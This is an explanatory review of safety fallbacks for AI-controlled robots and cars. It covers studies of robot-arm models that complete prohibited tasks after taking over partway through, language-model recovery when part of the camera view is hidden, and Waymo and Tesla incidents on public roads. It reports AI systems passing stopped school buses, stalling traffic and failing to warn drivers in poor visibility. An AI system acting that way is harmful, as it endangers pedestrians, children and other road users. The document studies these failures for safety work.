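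Stored refuges would also go out of date much faster for a car than for a hovering drone. During the 5.8-second search, the car would pass many of the places in the image. Allowing for braking, a refuge would have to be about 100 metres ahead to be useful when the search ended, and another vehicle might have taken it by then. A map of lay-bys and wide shoulders could provide more distant candidates. Ganai and colleagues name moving refuges, such as a gap in the next lane, as future work.

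### Stopping partway through an action

A robot-control model that has learned not to start a task may still finish it if it takes over partway through. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found this in *Teaching Vision-Language-Action Models to Stop Safely*, using OpenVLA-OFT to control a simulated robot arm. They retrained the model in several ways to avoid a prohibited task while keeping its other skills. Then they let the original model begin the task and handed control to the retrained one, either soon after the gripper had closed or about halfway through the rest of the task.

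The table shows how often the arm completed the prohibited task from a normal start and after a handover. It also gives the share of handovers followed by an incident, such as a dropped object. The first column averages the paper's results for three groups of tasks.

| Training | Completed from the start | Completed after handover | Incidents after handover |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.1% | 99.7% | 12.1% |
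| Penalising the prohibited actions (NPO-RT) | 1.5% | 31.9% | 19.9% |
| Unlearning the task (VLA-Forget) | 0.4% | 30.9% | 20.3% |
| Returning to the home position | 0.2% | 11.6% | 4.1% |
| Holding still (SAFI) | 0.0% | 1.3% | 0.0% |

Tests that began only from a normal start would have made the last four methods look almost equally safe. The model trained to return home never turned on a stove from a normal start, but did so after 97.5% of early handovers and all of the later ones. When it took over while the arm was carrying a bottle, an incident followed in 65% of the later handovers. (The untrained model's 12.1% is less alarming than it looks, since most of those incidents involved items that it let fall into a basket, as the task required.)

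SAFI, the researchers' own method, uses demonstrations of the prohibited task but replaces the recorded actions with a command to keep the arm still and the gripper as it is. If Â is the model's predicted action, A the demonstrated action and h the holding command, training minimises

mean |Â − h| on the prohibited task + mean |Â − A| on the other tasks.

The second term preserves the arm's other skills. When Liu and colleagues removed it in two groups of tasks, the success rate on permitted tasks fell to zero in both. SAFI with the term included completed 93% to 97% of permitted tasks, at most 2.3 percentage points below the original model.

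The demonstrations also had to include states from the middle of the task. When Liu and colleagues taught the holding response using only states from before the gripper first closed, the model still completed almost every prohibited task after a handover. By the same logic, a driving fallback trained only from a standstill or in a clear lane may fail when it takes over halfway through a turn.

The study doesn't test cases where holding still is unsafe. Before training, the researchers checked that a scripted command to hold still would prevent each task without causing an incident, and left out tasks that failed this check. They suggest that a robot may need to put down an unstable object or move away from something it is touching, and leave these responses to future work. For a car, the equivalent cases would include stopping on a railway crossing, in a fast lane or in the path of an ambulance.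 A car moving at 50 km/h also can't hold its position at once, because it has to steer and monitor the road until it has stopped.

The scripted command did better than the trained model. In one set of later handovers, SAFI completed 6.9% of the prohibited tasks, and 9.4% when the researchers let it run twice as long. The script completed none either time and moved the held object less. The selection of tasks favoured the script, but the result still supports using a simple, separate controller when its response suits the situation. SAFI has the advantage of learning to recognise the prohibited task itself, whereas a script needs something else to trigger it. Liu and colleagues tested only one VLA, with one training run per setting, and did not use a physical robot.

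### Driving on with part of the view missing

Stopping for every obstruction would make a car useless in heavy traffic, so Hu and colleagues tried cautious driving instead. Their system, LLM-RCO, takes over from a driving network when part of the camera view is missing. A multimodal language model uses earlier frames to infer what may be in the missing area, such as a cyclist approaching at constant speed. It then plans either to move on carefully or to stop, observe and try again. Before the car carries out each planned action, simple rules check that the missing area hasn't changed unexpectedly and that that area and nearby road users don't fill too much of the image. If a check fails, the system makes a new plan.

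The researchers tested LLM-RCO in CARLA on 36 routes averaging 1.5 kilometres. They masked all the traffic lights, stop signs, pedestrians or bicycles that a detector found in the camera images. The table shows the driving score, which again combines route completion with penalties, for two driving networks. Each score is the average of three runs with GPT-4o-mini as the language model.

| Masked objects | InterFuser alone | InterFuser with LLM-RCO | TransFuser alone | TransFuser with LLM-RCO |
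|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic lights | 27.4 | 30.7 | 4.9 | 11.0 |
| Stop signs | 21.2 | 21.2 | 2.2 | 2.7 |
| Pedestrians | 15.1 | 20.0 | 0.3 | 1.9 |
| Bicycles | 36.5 | 41.8 | 6.5 | 9.1 |

With nothing masked, InterFuser scored 71.3 and TransFuser 13.2. LLM-RCO therefore recovered only a small part of InterFuser's loss, and its gains were similar to or smaller than the variation between runs. LLM-RCO's extra caution also cut InterFuser's average speed by 62% when bicycles were masked.

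The test provides little evidence about how the systems handle a hidden stop sign, because the researchers didn't count stop-sign violations when they had masked the signs, or red-light violations when they had masked the lights. A car could drive through every hidden stop sign without losing a point if it hit nothing. Leaving out these violations is fair for comparing how well the systems avoid collisions, but on a real road the car would still have broken the law and might have been hit by a vehicle from the side road that couldn't stop in time.

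The simulator's clock didn't count the time the language model took to answer. A second experiment had a 30-minute limit that included this time. With traffic lights masked, InterFuser completed 56% of the route with LLM-RCO and 45% without it. This test measures how waiting affects how long the trip takes, but a real car would also keep moving while the model was producing its answer.

The simple rules may have contributed more than the language model's planning. In an experiment with the time limit and one type of masked object, Hu and colleagues added the parts of LLM-RCO to TransFuser one at a time. The planner raised the score from 5.0 to 9.2, the inference about hidden objects raised it to 15.3, and the rule-based checks raised it to 26.5. Final limits on speed and distance brought it to 27.1. With InterFuser, the planner alone lowered the score, and the complete system gained only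 1.6 points. Hu and colleagues didn't compare LLM-RCO with a controller that only slows down and keeps its distance, so their results can't establish whether a car needs a language model for this.

LLM-RCO also took over exactly when the researchers masked an object, so it never faced a late or false alarm. FORTRESS and SAFI had a similar advantage, since Ganai and colleagues assumed a working monitor and Liu and colleagues chose when to hand over control. *AutoAgent0* (2026) describes a more complete test, which adds a monitor and a VLM-based recovery system to an existing driving model in closed-loop simulation. It evaluates the monitor on 160 routes not used for calibration, in pairs of one familiar and one altered route. The VLM plans its recovery from the front camera, so if mud or a patch in that camera's view caused the original mistake, the recovery could fail for the same reason.

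## Robotaxis and driver assistance on public roads: dark traffic lights, school buses and poor visibility

In most of these fallback tests, the researchers decided when the fallback took over. On a public road, the car has to recognise that it needs help, and a person or a system has to be ready to provide it. Three American cases show how this has worked in practice: Waymo robotaxis at dark traffic lights, Waymo robotaxis at stopped school buses, and Teslas in glare, fog and dust. These cases are evidence about ambiguity and fallback in deployed vehicles, but not about VLMs, because none appears in the records. Waymo's design includes a VLM, but neither the company nor the regulators connect it to these events, and the regulator describes Tesla's system only as cameras and related software.

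### Dark traffic lights in San Francisco

On Saturday 20 December 2025, a power cut put out traffic lights across San Francisco. Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) reported that 130,000 customers lost power at one point, and that videos showed Waymo cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing. Waymo gave its own explanation for the stops in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025).

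A traffic signal that looks unlit may have lost power, or it may be working but washed out by the sun. In a power cut, drivers should treat the junction as a four-way stop and take turns, and Waymo had designed its cars to do this. But a car would sometimes first ask for confirmation through remote assistance, in which a person elsewhere gives a driverless car information or advice. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution early in its deployment, and says they had worked in smaller outages. Its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday, but requests for confirmation rose so sharply that a backlog formed, and some cars held up traffic while they waited for an answer.

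Even a small excess of requests can cause long delays. Suppose that remote staff can answer 10 requests a minute and usually receive 4 (all figures here are invented). If a power cut raises the number to 13, the backlog grows by 3 a minute. After an hour, 180 cars are waiting, and a new request takes 18 minutes to reach the front of the queue. Even when demand returns to 4 a minute, the staff need another half an hour to clear the backlog. The example ignores the fact that a waiting car can't reach another junction and ask again. A company that plans its staffing around average demand assumes that its cars will need help at different times, but a power cut makes them all need it at once.

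A stopped car can also be a hazard. Other drivers have to steer round it at a junction with no working lights, and it may block an ambulance. Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law and policy, noted that some of the robotaxis were blocking each other. Staff might then have to free the cars in a particular order, which is difficult if the system treats each car separately. Waymo eventually paused the service and told its cars to pull over and park, which is much closer to a minimal risk condition than waiting at a junction. It then brought them back to their depots in waves.

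Waymo responded by giving its cars information about regional power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively. Like the map in the example of the hidden speed limit digit, this information makes one reading of an ambiguous image much more likely. But people will check fewer of the cars' decisions, including at junctions where a police officer is directing traffic, as happened that weekend. The company also promised to improve its emergency plans and its training for first responders. It gave no figures for requests, remote staff or stalled cars, so outsiders can't judge how large an emergency the new arrangements could handle.

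### Stopped school buses

Texas law requires drivers to stop for a school bus that is displaying its stop signals, and to stay stopped. Waymo's cars often stopped as required. In *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, Waymo explained that the cars also had a rule against obstructing priority vehicles, including school buses. In August 2025, it changed how the software predicted other road users' behaviour. After this change, a car waiting for a school bus could wrongly classify itself as obstructing the bus and drive on to clear the road. The fault was therefore in prediction and in how the software ranked the two rules, not in recognising the bus.

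| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 August 2025 | Waymo releases the software with the fault |
| 22 September 2025 | A car slows to 5 mph, then passes a bus with its stop arm out |
| 17 October 2025 | NHTSA opens an investigation |
| 5–17 November 2025 | Waymo installs a fix |
| 10 December 2025 | Waymo files a recall covering 3,067 vehicles |
| 12 January 2026 | A car in Austin passes a bus after a remote agent's wrong answer |
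| 23 January 2026 | The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) opens an investigation |
| 6 November 2026 | NHTSA opens a query into whether the fix was adequate |

NHTSA began its investigation after a media report of one incident. According to NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), a Waymo with no safety operator came out of a side street, drove across the front of a stopped school bus and turned left around it, passing close to students who were getting off. NHTSA thought similar incidents had very likely already occurred, because the fleet was driving about two million miles a week. Waymo linked 12 citations to the fault, all from before it finished installing the fix, and reported no collisions.

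The Austin incident of 12 January came after the fix and happened differently. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes a clear, dry morning, with the bus's red lights flashing and both stop arms extended. The Waymo, coming from the opposite direction, was the first vehicle to stop. It then sent a remote agent in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. The car would have obeyed the law if it had kept waiting, so the fallback to a remote agent caused the violation. The preliminary report doesn't explain the agent's answer, and the board has yet to determine a probable cause.

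Five human drivers also passed the bus, four of them before the agent replied. One check suggested earlier for doubtful signs was to see whether other road users were obeying them, but here that check would have supported the wrong answer.

Even a very reliable agent may not be enough to overrule the car. Suppose that the car's own sensors indicate a 90% chance that the signals are active, and that agents answer wrongly 1% of the time (both figures are invented). After a "No", the chance that the signals are active is still

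(0.9 × 0.01) / (0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.99) = 8.3%.

That is far too high when the car could wait a little longer. Requiring a second "No" from an agent who judged the scene independently would reduce it to about 0.1%, but would double the work for remote staff. Waymo could instead forbid its cars to pass while they detect an extended stop arm, whatever the agent answers, though a false detection might then leave a car stuck.

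The violations continued into 2026. The Austin school district had documented 19 when it asked Waymo to stop operating during student pickup and drop-off. Topka, the head of NHTSA's defects office, followed up on the request with the company. CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* reported that Waymo refused and that at least four violations occurred after the update. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) gave totals of 23 for Austin and nine for Atlanta. Atlanta's count starts in May 2025, three months before the faulty release, so the fault in the recall may not explain every case there.

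Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reported that NHTSA had opened a recall query into 2,895 vehicles because most of the incidents it had identified came after the software fix. The query will examine whether the fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents, so opening it does not mean NHTSA has found that the fix failed. "Most" is hard to interpret because the faulty software was in wide use for only about two months before the fix, and much more time has passed since. The fix probably helped a great deal if 51% of the incidents came afterwards, but it may have done little if 95% did. NHTSA has kept the total confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026).

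Waymo says it has made significant improvements and has received no citations since March. Some violations could have gone uncited, because a citation requires somebody to record the incident and pursue it. Waymo also says its cars are safer around school buses than human drivers, whose violations in Austin had exceeded 10,000 a year. That may be true, but checking it requires knowing how many school buses each group met. NHTSA has asked Waymo for its figure, and the company has said publicly only that its cars meet thousands a week.

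In a separate case that January, a child ran out from behind a double-parked SUV near a school in Santa Monica, and a Waymo hit her, causing minor injuries. Waymo says the car detected her as soon as she began to emerge and braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. Waymo estimates, using its own model, that an attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. NHTSA is investigating how the car should behave near schools, including its speed, since even immediate detection can come too late if a car approaches a blind spot too fast.

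### Teslas in glare, fog and dust

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, is a driver-assistance system, so the person in the driver's seat must take over when it can't cope. It relies entirely on cameras. When Tesla began phasing out radar in mid-2021, it added software to detect poor camera visibility and warn the driver. The investigation concerns this software, which is a runtime monitor.

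NHTSA opened an investigation into Tesla's FSD in October 2024 after four crashes in poor visibility. On 18 March 2026, it upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis covering an estimated 3.2 million vehicles. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) lists nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, the system that monitors the cameras failed to detect common conditions that impaired them, or gave no warning until immediately before the crash. NHTSA learned of some crashes only from Tesla's responses, and in each of these FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

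A last-moment warning gives the driver almost no chance. Suppose that a car is travelling at 110 km/h towards a stationary vehicle, and that the driver takes 2.5 seconds to look up and respond, then brakes at 6 m/s². The car needs

30.6 × 2.5 + 30.6² / (2 × 6) = 154 metres

to stop, so the warning has to come about five seconds before the car would reach the vehicle. In thick fog, a camera may not see that far. The monitor therefore has to react to the fog itself, without waiting for the software to miss something. A drop in the main model's confidence is no substitute, since some of the VLMs tested with glare apparently stayed just as confident.

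Tesla started developing an update to the monitor in June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash. According to Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes. NHTSA noted in its closing record of the earlier evaluation that it still didn't know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it. It also mentioned Tesla's April 2025 claim that a "direct photon-counting" technique eliminates the effect of glare on its cameras.

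The case was still open on 2 July 2026, when NHTSA demanded test results for that technique in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). It also asked how much time passes between a loss of visibility, its detection, the warning and FSD disengaging. NHTSA suggested that the drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that conditions were beyond FSD's abilities, or that they were responsible for intervening. If so, an earlier warning would help only if it also made clear what the driver had to do.

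An engineering analysis is not a finding of a defect, and nine crashes don't give a crash rate without mileage figures. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data had kept it from identifying such crashes consistently, so there may have been more. NHTSA is examining six further incidents and has asked for monthly mileage with and without FSD, which would allow a better comparison of driving with and without the system.

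### Standards and binding rules

None of these records shows a broken component. ISO 21448, a 2022 standard on the "safety of the intended functionality", covers hazards that arise when everything works as designed but the design can't cope with the situation. An older standard, ISO 26262, covers malfunctions such as a failed camera. Under ISO 21448, developers identify conditions that could trigger a hazard, such as low sun, and estimate the possible harm. They then improve the design or restrict where the car may drive, test it against the known hazards and search for unknown ones. ISO/PAS 8800, from 2024, covers AI in vehicles, including training data, the argument that a model is safe enough for its task, and monitoring after release.

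Both documents are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them, and ISO 21448 lets developers set their own criteria for acceptable risk. A developer could follow the standard's process carefully and still overlook the possibility that hundreds of cars will request help at the same time.

In the European Union, Regulation 2022/1426 sets the conditions for approving fully automated driving systems before sale. The federal powers used in the three American cases applied once the cars were on the road. Companies had to report crashes and file recalls, and NHTSA could demand information. Its letter to Waymo warned of penalties of up to $27,874 per violation per day for failing to respond.

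### A proposed test for VLMs

In a study from Gothenburg, *Towards Systematic Qualification of Vision-Language Models for Automotive Perception Systems*, Mahawatta Dona, Rokanas and colleagues (2026) propose a test that developers could run on a VLM before putting it in a car. They argue that existing standards give too little concrete guidance for such models, but they rely on a 2018 analysis that predates ISO/PAS 8800 by six years. They also write that a VLM used as a safety component would have to meet the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. For cars, however, the Act leaves most of those requirements to later rules under vehicle-approval law.

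The team took 1,000 daytime images from the front camera in nuScenes, a public driving dataset, all recorded in Boston. Three models had to list every car, bus, truck, bicycle, motorcycle and pedestrian on the road, along with the colour of each traffic light. Two people labelled the images by hand, and software compared the lists. If G is the correct list and L the model's list, with repeated objects counted separately, the error rate for an image is

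(|L \ G| + |G \ L|) / |G ∪ L|.

Suppose an image shows two cars, a pedestrian and a red light, and the model lists one car, a red light and a bus. It has invented one object and missed two, which makes three errors among the five objects in the combined list, an error rate of 60%. Mahawatta Dona and colleagues call this the hallucination rate, although it also includes missed objects.

| Model | Images with no error | Average error rate | Objects invented | Objects missed |
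|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 7.8% | 73.3% | 1,418 | 2,862 |
| GPT-4o | 22.9% | 50.8% | 154 | 2,123 |
| GPT-4.5-preview | 28.7% | 41.0% | 252 | 1,591 |

All three models missed more objects than they invented, and omissions made up 93% of GPT-4o's errors. GPT-4.5-preview had the lowest error rate but invented more objects than GPT-4o, so the choice between them depends on which mistake is worse for the task. The combined error rate doesn't reflect how serious each mistake is, since a missed pedestrian counts the same as a missed car in a distant queue. All three are older, general-purpose models, so the results don't show how a current model trained for driving would do.

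The researchers compared this test with a check that could run in the car. LLaVA described each image five times, and GPT-4o judged whether the other four answers supported the first. In the first of two runs, the check rejected 305 of 310 wrong answers, but also 633 of 690 correct ones. Of the rejected answers, 33% were wrong, compared with 31% of all answers, so rejection was almost no help in identifying wrong answers. The average response time of six seconds was also far too slow for driving.

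The 690 correct answers are also hard to reconcile with the main results, where LLaVA described only 78 images without an error. The check may have counted only invented objects as errors, but the paper doesn't explain the difference.

The main test is a repeatable and easily understood way to rank models, but it has no pass mark for qualifying them, and 1,000 images are too few to support a strict one. If a model has probability p of making a dangerous mistake on each image, its chance of making none on n independent images is (1 − p)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that p is below a given limit, a developer needs a flawless result on about 3 divided by that limit images. A flawless result on 1,000 images would therefore show only that p is below about 0.3%. At that rate, a fleet that met 3,000 school buses a week could make dangerous mistakes with nine of them.

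The test also leaves out the conditions behind all three road cases. A model can label a traffic light red, green or yellow but not dark, and the list of objects includes buses but not their stop arms. The researchers chose daytime images without bad weather, which they acknowledge narrows the study. Adding these conditions would be straightforward, but a test of single images still couldn't detect a backlog of requests or a wrong answer from a remote agent.
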